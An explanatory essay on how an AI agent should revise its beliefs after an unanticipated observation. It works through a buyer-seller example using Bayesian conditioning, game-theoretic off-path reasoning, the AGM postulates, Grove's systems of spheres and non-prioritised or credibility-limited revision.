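# How an AI agent should revise its beliefs after an observation it did not anticipate

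## Why an unanticipated observation is a problem for a reasoning agent

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it accepts information that conflicts with them. The subject took shape in the 1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to computer scientists who needed procedures for updating databases and philosophers who wanted standards for a rational change of mind. It is best known for the AGM postulates, eight conditions on rational revision that grew out of a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Probability theorists encounter the same problem when an event of probability zero happens, as do game theorists when someone makes a move that no player expected. In each case, the observation proves that some earlier belief was wrong but usually doesn't show which one.

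### A buyer, a seller and a refusal

Suppose a software agent is buying a machine part for its owner. It offers 60. It believes two things about the seller:

- p: the seller accepts any offer above its cost.
- q: the seller's cost is 50.

From p and q it follows that the seller will accept. The seller refuses.

So p and q cannot both be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to drop. The buyer's next move depends on that choice. If it keeps p and drops q, the seller's cost must be at least 60, and only a higher offer will get the part. If it keeps q and drops p, the seller could sell at a profit and is holding out, perhaps as a tactic, so a higher offer may waste money. Dropping both is the cautious course, but it probably discards a true belief along with the false one and leaves the buyer very little to base an offer on.

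The two beliefs were in the buyer's belief set. An agent's belief set contains every sentence the agent accepts and everything that follows logically from those sentences. The buyer's set therefore also contained "The seller will accept 60", whether or not the buyer had drawn that conclusion. No real reasoner draws every conclusion, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, which is usually more than it has worked out.

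### What Bayes' rule does with the refusal

Belief in this sense is all or nothing. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and for credences there is a standard rule of change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, an agent that learns E sets its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. If one surviving possibility was twice as probable as another before, it still is afterwards. In symbols, the new credence in A is

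P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Bayes' rule is the same formula with the top line rewritten: P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E).

The rule works well if the buyer has some doubts. Suppose its credence that p is false is 0.05, its credence that q is false is 0.10, the two are independent, and the seller refuses an offer of 60 whenever either belief is false. The probability of a refusal is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. After a refusal, the credence that q is false rises to 0.10/0.145, about 0.69, and the credence that p is false rises to 0.05/0.145, about 0.34, so the buyer should attribute the refusal mostly to an error in its estimate of the cost.

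Now take the doubts away, so that the buyer is certain of both p and q. A refusal has probability zero, and

P(q | refusal) = P(q and refusal) / P(refusal) = 0/0.

The expression 0/0 has no single value, because every number x satisfies x × 0 = 0. For this reason, Bonanno (2015), in a game theory textbook, restricts the rule to events of positive probability and treats events of zero probability separately.

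If the doubts had been a thousand times smaller, 0.00005 and 0.0001, the buyer would still have been about two-thirds sure after the refusal that q was the false belief, because that probability depends on the ratio between the two doubts and hardly at all on their size. When both doubts are exactly zero, there is no ratio, and the buyer's credences don't indicate which belief it held more firmly.

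### Three kinds of surprise

An observation can be unanticipated in three ways, and they call for different treatment.

An unanticipated observation may be merely improbable. Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions of 1919 found that the Sun deflects starlight, as Einstein had predicted, and the result surprised physicists. A physicist who had given that result a credence of one in a thousand could still use Bayes' rule to calculate every new credence. The changes were drastic because the result ruled out possibilities that had held most of the physicist's credence.

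An unanticipated observation may be a null event, which the agent can describe but gives probability zero. The buyer that is certain of p and q understands what a refusal would be and includes refusals among its possibilities, but gives them probability zero. Several theories supply rules for null events, and all of them require something beyond the agent's ordinary credences.

An agent may also observe something it had never conceived of. Suppose the seller answers with a proposal to lease the part, and the buyer has no notion of leasing. The buyer has no event E to put into the conditional probability formula, so it can't even reach the step where it would divide by zero. Awareness growth, which has its own literature, is the process of coming to conceive of a possibility one had not considered.

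An obvious reply to the problem of null events is to give every logically consistent proposition a credence greater than zero, a norm philosophers call Regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to it. First, ordinary conditioning violates the norm whenever the agent learns something, because learning E reduces the credence in not-E to zero. If the buyer conditions on an invoice that puts the cost at 50, the credence in every other cost drops to zero, and later rescaling cannot raise it again, even if the invoice was a forgery. Defenders can switch to Jeffrey conditionalization, a softer rule that need not reduce any credence to zero. The second objection concerns continuous quantities. Someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin has zero credence that the coin is exactly fair, and this does not seem irrational. Some defenders respond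 by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number, though these have critics too.

Even where Regularity is workable, it helps less than it seems to. The buyer with tiny doubts got an answer only because one doubt was twice the other, and Regularity doesn't settle which doubt should be larger or why. It also doesn't help the buyer who has never heard of leasing, who can't assign any credence to leasing specifically.

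### Why designers of AI agents care

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about probably cannot hold enough hypotheses to ensure that the truth is always among them. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalises this by modelling the agent as a process that runs inside a finite portion of its environment, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

Vast computing power would not remove the difficulty either. AIXI, a theoretical agent far too demanding to run, applies Bayes' rule to every environment in a very large class (the "lower semicomputable" ones, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). AIXI itself falls outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when an AIXI agent's world contains a second AIXI, the agent's hypotheses therefore do not include its actual environment, and theorems that assume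 they do no longer apply. A buying agent has a simpler version of this problem when it bargains with a seller as sophisticated as itself.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the puzzles facing agents that are part of their environment, discusses what happens without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent still predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. If a hypothesis h starts with credence π(h), the agent assigns any sequence of data at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns it, so the agent's total logarithmic loss can exceed that of h by at most log(1/π(h)). For a hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand, that is about ten bits over the agent's whole life. But the guarantee covers only predictions. The agent's credences may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities,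 such as the seller's cost, may be badly wrong.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) models how such an agent can settle into error. The agent comes to believe the available hypotheses closest to the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another). The data depend on the agent's actions, which are rational given its beliefs. To apply this to the buyer, suppose all its hypotheses assume p and differ only over the seller's cost, which can be as high as 100. The seller's cost is 50, and the seller is holding out for 90. The buyer treats each refusal as evidence of a higher cost, raises its offer step by step, and ends up paying 90 in the belief that the seller is barely breaking even. The buyer never has to divide by zero, because every refusal had positive probability under some hypothesis, so nothing in the arithmetic shows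 that the right hypothesis is missing.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) warns that Bayesian methods can yield confidently wrong credences and unbounded regret when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true one. Regret is the reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy. The paper tests an agent that keeps a set of imprecise hypotheses and picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value. This agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. Its rule is meant for acting safely when beliefs may be wrong, so a buyer that follows it still doesn't know whether p or q was the mistake.

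### The same example as a game

Game theorists have studied surprising moves closely, and their terms can describe the buyer's situation. A game tree shows every way an interaction can go. Each branching point is a decision, each branch is an available action, and each end point is an outcome. In a two-move version of the example, chance first sets the seller's cost at 50 or 70. The buyer then offers 60 or 80, and the seller accepts or refuses, so the tree has eight end points.

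An information set is the set of points in a game that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. The buyer makes its offer without seeing the cost, so the point where the cost is 50 and the point where it is 70 form a single information set. The seller sees both the cost and the offer, so it has four information sets with one point each.

A strategy is a plan that specifies one action for every information set at which the player might have to move. With two possible answers in each of four situations, the seller has 16 strategies. Belief p rules out all but two of them because it fixes the seller's answer in every situation except the one where the seller has a cost of 70 and hears an offer of 60.

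A point is off-path if play reaches it with probability zero when everyone plays as expected. The buyer expects the seller to accept its offer of 60, so a refusal takes it off-path. The buyer could now be at a point where the cost is 50 and the seller has turned down a profit, or at one where the cost is 70 and the seller has sensibly declined a loss. If the buyer gets another move, these two points form its information set, and asking whether to give up p or q amounts to asking which point it is at.

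Belief p assumes more than common sense on the seller's part, so it may not be the safer of the two. In an example from Bonanno, Amy and Beth are dissolving a partnership worth $100,000. Amy can offer an even split or one of 70 to 30 in her own favour. If Beth rejects the offer, they go to court, and Beth ends up with $20,000 after legal fees. If Beth cares only about money, she will take the $30,000. But she may prefer to give up $10,000 to teach Amy a lesson. A seller that finds a price of 60 insulting can likewise give up money to reject it.

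### Doubting the message, or the date

The buyer has two more ways out, and each of them would let it say that p and q were right all along.

The refusal might not be genuine, since a garbled transmission or a forged reply would look the same to the buyer. The AGM postulates don't allow for this suspicion, because one of them, Success, requires the agent to accept whatever sentence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys alternatives that let the agent reject the sentence. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a contradicting sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In David Makinson's screened revision (1997), some core beliefs are immune, and the agent rejects anything inconsistent with them. Such rules are sensible for an agent that reads messages from strangers, but the agent must still choose which belief to give up. A message did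 arrive, and the buyer presumably held a belief, r, that messages on this channel were reliable. To keep both p and q, it must give up r, so it now has three candidates instead of two. The discussion below assumes the refusal is genuine.

The other way out is that the world has changed. Perhaps the cost was 50 when the buyer looked it up, and the seller's own supplier has raised its prices since. Researchers distinguish revision, which takes in new information about an unchanged world, from update, which takes in the news that the world has changed. The same sentence can call for different conclusions under each. Say the buyer believes that the part is in stock in the north warehouse or the south one, possibly both, and then learns that the north warehouse has none. If this corrects its picture of a single moment, the part must be in the south. If a fire has just emptied the north warehouse,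 nothing follows about the south, because the stock may all have been in the north. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, who gave update its own postulates in 1991, obtained this result by changing each possible situation separately and then pooling the results, a method that *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) credits to an earlier idea of Marianne Winslett's. (Bayesians often say "updating" for conditioning on evidence, which is a different thing.)

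Revision and update differ less than they seem to. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, argue that revision can handle a changing world as long as it uses sentences whose truth does not vary with time. For example, "the block is on the table at time 0" stays true even if someone later moves the block. When they rewrote update with dated sentences, it met all the AGM requirements for revision except the demand that the agent's ranking of possibilities be total. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (2023) likewise traces the difference to two conditions, which revision imposes in a stronger form than update does. The buyer's belief can be dated in the same way. Let q be the claim that the seller's cost is 50 at the moment of the offer. If the supplier raised its prices an hour earlier, q was already false when the buyer relied on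 it, so the refusal is a case for revision.

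## The AGM postulates and Grove's spheres

AGM theorists distinguish three ways of changing a belief set K. In an expansion (K + a), the agent adds a sentence a and removes nothing. In a contraction (K ÷ a), it removes a and adds nothing. In a revision (K * a), it adds a and removes whatever it must to make the result consistent.

Logic alone determines the result of an expansion. Let Cn(A) be the set of all sentences that follow from those in A. Then K + a = Cn(K ∪ {a}), which means that the agent adds a to its old beliefs and draws every conclusion that follows. This works when the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, as when the buyer learns that the part is blue and had no opinion about its colour. It doesn't work for the refusal, because the buyer's belief set is Cn({p, q}) and the refusal implies ¬(p ∧ q), that p and q are not both true. (The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means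 "and", and ∨ means "or".) In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so after an expansion the buyer would believe every sentence, including that the cost is 50 and that it is 5,000.

Contraction and revision are harder because logic does not determine a single result (Peppas and Williams 1995, *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*). Theorists therefore set conditions that any acceptable result must meet. In the examples below, the buyer learns only ¬(p ∧ q) from the refusal.

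### The eight postulates

Six of the conditions are basic.

1. Closure: K * a = Cn(K * a). The revised beliefs include everything that follows from them. If the buyer still accepts p after the refusal, it must also accept that the cost is not 50, because ¬q follows from p and ¬(p ∧ q).
2. Success: a ∈ K * a. The agent ends up believing the new sentence. The buyer may not disregard the refusal, however firmly it expected the seller to accept.
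3. Inclusion: K * a ⊆ K + a. The agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new sentence together. A buyer that learns only that the part is blue may not conclude that the seller is short of cash.
4. Vacuity: if ¬a ∉ K, then K + a ⊆ K * a. If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. The buyer may not use the news about the colour as an occasion to drop p.
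5. Consistency: if a is consistent, then K * a is consistent. The buyer may not accept the refusal and go on believing both p and q.
6. Extensionality: if a and b are logically equivalent, then K * a = K * b. The wording of the news makes no difference. The buyer may not give up p on hearing "p and q are not both true" and q on hearing "if p is true, q is false".

Inclusion and Vacuity together make revision the same as expansion whenever the news is compatible with K, though Vacuity is open to dispute even in this case. Neither constrains revision after the refusal, since K + a is then the whole language and the condition in Vacuity fails. The other four basic postulates still apply, but none of them favours p over q.

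Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, trace the postulates to the principles that revision should accept the new information, stay consistent unless that information is itself contradictory, and otherwise preserve the old beliefs, in that order of priority. They also expect the result not to depend on how the information is worded, which they consider slightly more controversial.

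The two supplementary postulates concern news that comes in parts.

7. Superexpansion: K * (a ∧ b) ⊆ (K * a) + b.
8. Subexpansion: if ¬b ∉ K * a, then (K * a) + b ⊆ K * (a ∧ b).

Superexpansion and Subexpansion both compare revising by a and b together with revising by a and then simply adding b. Under Superexpansion, every belief that results from revising by both together also results from the two-step procedure. Under Subexpansion, the converse holds as long as b is compatible with what the agent believes after revising by a.

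Suppose the buyer would conclude from a bare refusal that exactly one of p and q is false. The seller instead sends a fuller message, refusing and saying that its cost is not 50. The statement about cost is compatible with the conclusion the buyer would draw from the refusal alone, and together they imply that p is true and q is false. Subexpansion forbids the buyer to respond to the fuller message by giving up p as well as q. Now suppose a more cautious buyer would conclude from a bare refusal only that p and q are not both true. Adding "the cost is not 50" to that conclusion would still leave it with no view about p. Superexpansion forbids this buyer to form one when it receives the refusal and the statement about cost together.

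*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that Superexpansion becomes Inclusion, and Subexpansion becomes Vacuity, when a is a tautology, meaning a sentence that is true whatever happens. This is because revising a consistent belief set by a tautology leaves it unchanged.

Hans Rott found a single condition that can replace both supplementary postulates when the basic six hold. It requires K * (a ∨ b) to equal K * a, K * b, or their intersection. The refusal is a disjunction of this kind, because "p and q are not both true" is equivalent to ¬p ∨ ¬q. So after the refusal, the buyer must believe what it would if it learned that p is false, what it would if it learned that q is false, or only what those two sets of beliefs have in common.

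### Building a revision out of remainders

The postulates describe which revisions are acceptable but not how to carry one out. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, where a natural idea is to strike out as little as possible. A remainder of K with respect to a is a subset of K that does not imply a but would if any other member of K were added back.

The buyer has to stop believing p ∧ q to make room for the refusal. Its belief set contains eight sentences if logically equivalent sentences count as one. The three remainders have four sentences each. They are the consequences of p, the consequences of q, and the consequences of p ↔ q, the claim that p and q are either both true or both false. The buyer believes p ↔ q because it follows from p and q, and p ↔ q does not imply p ∧ q on its own.

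A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the sentences that all the selected remainders share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, called this partial meet contraction. A revision then takes one more step, given by the Levi identity:

K * a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a.

Under Isaac Levi's formula, the agent first removes the negation of the news from its beliefs, to avoid a contradiction, and then adds the news. The first step is called contraction and the second expansion. All the difficult choices are in the contraction. For the buyer, those choices are as follows.

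| Remainders selected | What the buyer keeps | What it believes after adding the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The one with p | p | p is true, q is false |
| The one with q | q | q is true, p is false |
| The one with p ↔ q | p and q stand or fall together | Both are false |
| Those with p and with q | At least one is true | Exactly one is true |
| All three | Only logical truths | At most one is true |

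Both extremes of the method give bad results. An agent that always selects a single remainder gives up no more than it must, but after a surprise it has an opinion about everything. Suppose the buyer had no view on whether it will snow in Oslo tomorrow. Its belief set still contains "p ∧ q, or it will snow" and "p ∧ q, or it will not snow", because both follow from p ∧ q. Any remainder is large enough to contain at least one of them, so when the buyer adds ¬(p ∧ q), it has to conclude either that it will snow or that it will not. At the other extreme, an agent that always selects every remainder keeps only the news and its consequences, so one refusal would make the buyer forget what it was buying.

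Alchourrón and his co-authors proved in 1985 that partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy a set of basic postulates. The result extends to revision through the Levi identity, so an operation is a partial meet revision if and only if it satisfies the six basic revision postulates. Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2021) formalised the 1985 paper's operators for a proof assistant in *Belief Revision Theory*.

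To get all eight postulates, the selection function must also be orderly. It has to choose the best remainders according to one transitive ranking, whatever sentence the agent is removing. Suppose the buyer, on hearing the refusal, selects the remainder with p. It thereby ranks that remainder above the one with p ↔ q. If it learns instead that the cost is not 50, it must remove q, and these same two remainders are the candidates. A buyer that now selects p ↔ q has reversed its ranking. It would keep p after the refusal but give up p on learning that q is false, which breaks Subexpansion. (A ranking of the sentences themselves by epistemic entrenchment, how reluctantly the agent would give each of them up, leads to the same class of revisions.)

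### Grove's system of spheres

In *Two modellings for theory change*, Grove (1988) replaced sets of sentences with sets of possible worlds. Let [K] be the set of worlds in which everything in K is true, and [a] the set of worlds in which a is true. The more an agent believes, the fewer worlds [K] contains. If the agent believes only logical truths, [K] contains every world.

Grove borrowed the idea of nested spheres from David Lewis's theory of counterfactual conditionals. Let W be the set of all possible worlds. A system of spheres centred on [K] is a collection of sets of worlds, called spheres, that meets four conditions:

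- S1: Of any two spheres, one contains the other.
- S2: [K] is a sphere, and every sphere contains it.
- S3: W is a sphere.
- S4: For every sentence a, if any sphere overlaps [a], there is a smallest sphere that overlaps [a].

The agent considers a world in a smaller sphere more plausible than one that appears only in a larger sphere. S3 ensures that every consistent sentence is true in some world of at least one sphere, and S4 ensures that there is a smallest such sphere.

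S4 always holds when there are finitely many worlds, but it can fail when there are infinitely many. Suppose worlds differ only in the seller's cost, which can be any real number, and the buyer finds a cost more plausible the closer it is to 50. The buyer then learns that the cost is more than 60. A cost of 60.1 is closer to 50 than 61 is, 60.01 is closer still, and so on without end. Since no cost above 60 is the closest to 50, there is no smallest sphere containing a cost above 60, and the buyer has no sphere to use for the revision. To exclude such cases, Falakh and colleagues impose the corresponding condition on rankings of worlds, which they call min-completeness.

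When the conditions hold, an agent revising by a finds the smallest sphere that overlaps [a] and takes the worlds in the overlap. It then believes whatever is true in all of them. If a is a contradiction, no world makes it true, and the agent ends up believing every sentence in the language.

If a is compatible with K, [K] itself is the smallest sphere containing worlds where a is true, so the agent only discards the worlds in [K] where a is false. *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision* (2026) uses the word "revises" only when a is incompatible with K and the agent has to move to worlds outside [K].

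The buyer's two beliefs give four worlds:

| World | p | q | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | The cost is 50, and the seller accepts any profit |
| B | True | False | The seller accepts any profit, but the cost is not 50 |
| C | False | True | The cost is 50, but the seller doesn't accept every profitable offer |
| D | False | False | The buyer is wrong on both counts |

Before the refusal, the buyer believes p and q, so [K] contains only A. Suppose the buyer's spheres are {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. The refusal is true in B, C and D. The smallest sphere that overlaps those three worlds is {A, B}, and the overlap is B alone. The buyer concludes that p is true and q is false, and raises its offer.

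If C were nearer than B, the buyer would follow the same procedure but keep q and treat the seller as holding out. If B and C were equally near, the spheres would be {A}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. The overlap would then be B and C, and the buyer would believe that exactly one of its two beliefs was false but have no view about which. That is more informative than dropping both p and q, because the buyer has still ruled out D.

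A single system of spheres also determines how an agent would respond to news it never receives. In the original ordering, if the buyer learned outright that p was false, C and D would be compatible with the news. The smallest sphere containing either is {A, B, C}, so the buyer would settle on world C and keep its belief about the cost. With three worlds outside the centre and ties allowed, there are 13 possible systems, which together give seven different responses to the refusal, one for each non-empty set of worlds from B, C and D.

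*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) gives an example in which a surprising observation leaves one belief unchanged. Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and she thinks that weather forecasts are never wrong. She then learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, so either forecasts are sometimes wrong or it will rain on Wednesday. If she holds the belief about Wednesday least firmly, the nearest worlds compatible with what she has learned are those in which forecasts are reliable and it rains on both days. She therefore comes to expect rain on Wednesday and keeps her belief about Tuesday, which the forecast supports.

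Spheres can also guide a contraction. To stop believing a, the agent adds to [K] the nearest worlds in which a is false. Contraction then satisfies Recovery, the much-debated postulate that an agent regains all its original beliefs if it gives up a and later adds it back. This holds because adding a removes exactly the worlds that the contraction added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later tells the reader that Cleopatra had a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

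Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an alternative that avoids Recovery. The agent adds every world in the smallest sphere that contains a world where a is false, including the worlds where a is true. The choice makes no difference to revision, because the agent then adds the belief ¬a, which removes the extra worlds.

### Why the postulates and the spheres coincide

Grove's representation theorem of 1988 has two directions:

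- Given any system of spheres centred on [K], the procedure above defines a revision of K that satisfies all eight postulates.
- Given any revision of K that satisfies all eight postulates, there is a system of spheres centred on [K] from which the procedure produces exactly that revision.

Most of the postulates follow quickly from the sphere construction. Whatever follows from sentences true throughout a set of worlds is also true throughout it, which gives Closure. Every world in the overlap makes a true, which gives Success. By S3 and S4, the overlap is nonempty whenever a is consistent, which gives Consistency. Equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they lead to the same overlap, which gives Extensionality. If a is compatible with K, the overlap is [K] ∩ [a], so revision gives the same result as expansion, and both Inclusion and Vacuity hold. If a is incompatible with K,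 Inclusion holds trivially and Vacuity doesn't apply.

The supplementary postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, also hold. Let S be the smallest sphere that overlaps [a], and suppose b is compatible with K * a. Then b is true in some world that is in both S and [a], so S overlaps [a ∧ b]. No smaller sphere overlaps [a ∧ b], because none overlaps [a]. S is therefore also the smallest sphere that overlaps [a ∧ b], and the worlds left after revising by a ∧ b are the worlds left after revising by a in which b is true. So revising by a ∧ b gives the same result as revising by a and then adding b. If b is not compatible with K * a, then (K * a) + b is the whole language, so Superexpansion is trivially true and Subexpansion does not apply.

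*On an Error in Grove's Proof* (Priest and Tanaka 1997) identified an error in Grove's published proof of this step. Grove assumed that if you start with a set of worlds and collect the sentences true in all of them, the worlds where all those sentences are true will be the original set, but the resulting set can be larger. Suppose a language has infinitely many basic sentences, and X is the set of all worlds except one. Any sentence that isn't a tautology is false in more than one world, so it is false somewhere in X. The only sentences true throughout X are therefore tautologies, which are also true in the missing world. The problem can't arise with the buyer's four worlds, because for each set of them there is a sentence true in exactly those worlds. Huber's survey repeats Grove's assumption without restricting it to finite languages.

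Priest and Tanaka give two repairs, and the theorem holds under both. The first, which Grove suggested in correspondence, keeps the original set of worlds in the argument instead of replacing it. It relies on the fact that adding b to the sentences true throughout a set of worlds gives exactly the sentences true throughout its b-worlds. If c is true in all the b-worlds of the set, then "if b, then c" is true in the whole set, so c follows once the agent adds b. The step from b and "if b, then c" to c fails in some non-classical logics, including standard logics designed to tolerate contradictions. The second repair works more widely but requires each sphere to be the set of worlds in which some single sentence is true. Priest and Tanaka find this reasonable for a finite agent, which can only work with theories it can write down in finite form.

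The proof in the opposite direction derives a ranking of worlds from the way an agent revises. In a finite language, a simple way to compare any two worlds is to have the agent revise by the sentence "one of these two is the actual world" and check which remains possible under its new beliefs. To compare B with C, for instance, the buyer learns that exactly one of p and q is true. If it then believes p, B is nearer than C; if it believes neither p nor q, they are tied. Success and Consistency guarantee that at least one of the two worlds remains possible, so any two worlds can be compared. Inclusion and Vacuity put the worlds of [K] at the centre.

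The supplementary postulates guarantee that these comparisons are never circular. Suppose B is at least as near as C, and C is at least as near as D, and the buyer revises by "the actual world is B, C or D". If C survived without B, then by the supplementary postulates C would also be strictly nearer than B in a direct comparison, contrary to the assumption. If D alone survived, it would be strictly nearer than C in the same way, which is also contrary to the assumption. So B survives, and it therefore also survives a direct comparison with D and is at least as near as D. The comparisons therefore form a plausibility order, and the spheres are its successive levels.

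This argument uses sentences of the form "B, C or D", so it works only in a language with "or". Falakh and colleagues studied weaker languages. In propositional Horn logic, whose sentences are built from rules such as "if a and b, then c", some revisions satisfy the AGM requirements but do not correspond to any transitive ranking. They prove that this cannot happen in any logic where sentences can be joined by "or".

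The theorem also depends on precise comparisons of plausibility, but an agent may have only a rough idea of how plausible each world is. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) represents this by giving each world a lower and an upper rank, with lower numbers more plausible. Revision keeps each world that is compatible with the news and whose lower rank is no higher than the smallest upper rank among the compatible worlds. Suppose A has rank 0, B has ranks 1 to 2, C has ranks 2 to 3, and D has rank 3. After the refusal, which rules out A, the smallest upper rank is B's, 2, so B and C remain and the buyer believes that exactly one of p and q is false. If the buyer instead learns that p is false, only C and D are compatible. The smallest upper rank is then 3, so both remain, and the buyer loses q, its belief about the cost. Subexpansion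 requires the buyer to keep q, because q follows from adding "p is false" to its beliefs after the refusal. Revisions of this kind still satisfy Success and Consistency.

### When the observation may be false or planted

The main objection to Success, already raised about forged messages, is that a sensible agent does not believe everything it hears. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, note that such an agent may also reject news that conflicts with beliefs it holds very firmly.

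A defender of Success can answer that the objection concerns what information to accept, and an agent can decide that before it revises. Falakh and colleagues describe revision as the operation for information that the agent takes to be correct beyond any doubt. The buyer can also treat only the arrival of a refusal message as its input. Its spheres must then rank worlds that differ in the reliability of the channel as well as in p and q. If p and q are true and the message is fake in the nearest world containing such a message, the buyer concludes that the message is fake. This keeps all eight postulates, but the buyer needs a view on whether a forged refusal is more plausible than a genuine one.

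Non-prioritised revision instead gives up Success, so new information no longer automatically takes priority over old beliefs. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects news that is inconsistent with its core beliefs, X ∩ K, which are the beliefs it currently holds from a set X of potential core beliefs. Suppose the buyer's only core belief is that its owner will pay at most 80. The refusal is consistent with that, so the buyer accepts it and must choose between p and q as before. The buyer would reject a message claiming that the owner will now pay 500.

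This protection helps only if the core is correct. If the owner really has raised the limit, the buyer can never learn of it this way. Booth's *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* starts from a similar model and adds a second operation that revises the core. The agent then needs a way to tell which messages should be allowed to trigger that operation.

Credibility-limited revision instead uses a set of credible sentences. If a is credible, the agent revises by a in the ordinary way; otherwise, it leaves its beliefs unchanged. The set usually has to meet certain conditions, for example that whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) restates a theorem by Booth, Fermé, Konieczny and Pino Pérez that expresses the idea in terms of worlds. The agent ranks only some of the worlds, including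 all those in [K], and ignores any sentence that is true only in the unranked worlds. In terms of spheres, this means dropping S3, so the largest sphere need not contain every world. If the buyer's largest sphere is {A, B, C}, it can accept the refusal, which is true in B and C, but it ignores a message that denies both p and q, which is true only in D.

Garapa and colleagues add an intermediate response. Their agent has an inner and an outer group of spheres. It accepts news that is true somewhere in the inner group. If the news is true only in the outer group, the agent doesn't accept it but stops believing the opposite. It ignores news that is true in none of the spheres. Suppose the inner group contains only {A} and the outer group adds {A, B}. When the buyer receives the refusal, it keeps A and adds B to the worlds it considers possible. It still believes that the seller accepts any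 profit, is no longer sure of the cost, and does not yet believe that the refusal is genuine. This may well be the best of the three responses for an agent that can ask for confirmation before it makes another offer.

These rules test only what a sentence says, not where it came from, which is a limitation when messages may be planted. A forged refusal passes as easily as a real one, because sellers do refuse offers, while a true report of something extraordinary fails. To guard against forgery, an agent has to include facts about the source in the sentence it evaluates.

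An incredible report may also become credible once someone explains it. In an example that Booth and Varzinczak adapt from Fermé, an agent hears that its five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. It does not accept the report at first, but becomes willing to believe it after learning that the King visited a local school. The agent accepts "the King visited the school and had lunch with my nephew", which implies that the King had lunch with the nephew, yet it would not accept that consequence by itself. To handle this case, credibility-limited revision must drop its usual rule that the consequences of a credible sentence are also credible.

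Booth and Varzinczak obtain this behaviour by letting a world's upper rank fall below its lower rank. Such a world can never survive, but its low upper rank can still eliminate others. For example, the world with the lunch but no school visit might have a lower rank of 5 and an upper rank of 1, and the world with both events might have lower and upper ranks of 3. When the agent hears only about the lunch, both worlds are candidates, the smallest upper rank is 1, and neither survives. Accepting the report, as Success requires, would make the agent's beliefs inconsistent, so the agent sets it aside as incredible. When the agent hears about the lunch and the visit together, only the world with both is a candidate, and it survives. The buyer could likewise set aside a puzzling refusal and accept it once the seller mentions a rival offer of 90, although a forger could mention such an offer too.

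## Whether the postulates say which beliefs to keep

Grove's theorem shows that every revision that satisfies the postulates corresponds to some system of spheres, but it doesn't identify one system as correct. Each of the 13 possible rankings of B, C and D gives a revision that satisfies all eight postulates. These rankings divide among the seven responses to the refusal as follows.

| Nearest worlds | Rankings that put them nearest | What the buyer believes about p and q |
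|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | p is true, q is false |
| C | 3 | q is true, p is false |
| D | 3 | Both are false |
| B and C | 1 | Exactly one is false |
| B and D | 1 | q is false, no view on p |
| C and D | 1 | p is false, no view on q |
| B, C and D | 1 | At least one is false |

No postulate forbids a buyer from settling on D, although that choice is hard to defend. The buyer concludes that both beliefs are false, when the refusal proves only that at least one of them is.

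The number of belief sets the postulates permit grows very quickly with the number of beliefs. If an agent has ten independent beliefs and learns only that they are not all true, 1,023 possible worlds remain. Any nonempty set of those worlds is an acceptable result, so the postulates permit 2^1023 − 1 different belief sets, a number with 308 digits.

The postulates do link an agent's response to one piece of news with its responses to others. A buyer that settles on B after the refusal must also settle on B if it learns instead that exactly one of p and q is true. But if it learns that p is false, it may settle on C, settle on D or leave both open, which is why three rankings share the first row. Similarly, in economics, a shopper's consistent choices reveal a preference ordering, but consistency doesn't determine whether the shopper should prefer tea or coffee. Rott notes in *Two Dogmas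 of Belief Revision* that one can regard epistemic entrenchment, the ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly an agent gives them up, as a revealed preference of this kind.

### Does AGM minimise change?

The AGM postulates don't require an agent to change its beliefs as little as possible when new information contradicts them. Only Inclusion and Vacuity can be read as calling for minimal change, and they don't constrain what the agent keeps in that case. Requiring minimal change would be the obvious way to narrow the choice, and Gärdenfors, Makinson and many later writers presented it as the main idea behind AGM. Rott did too, but later came to regard it as a dogma.

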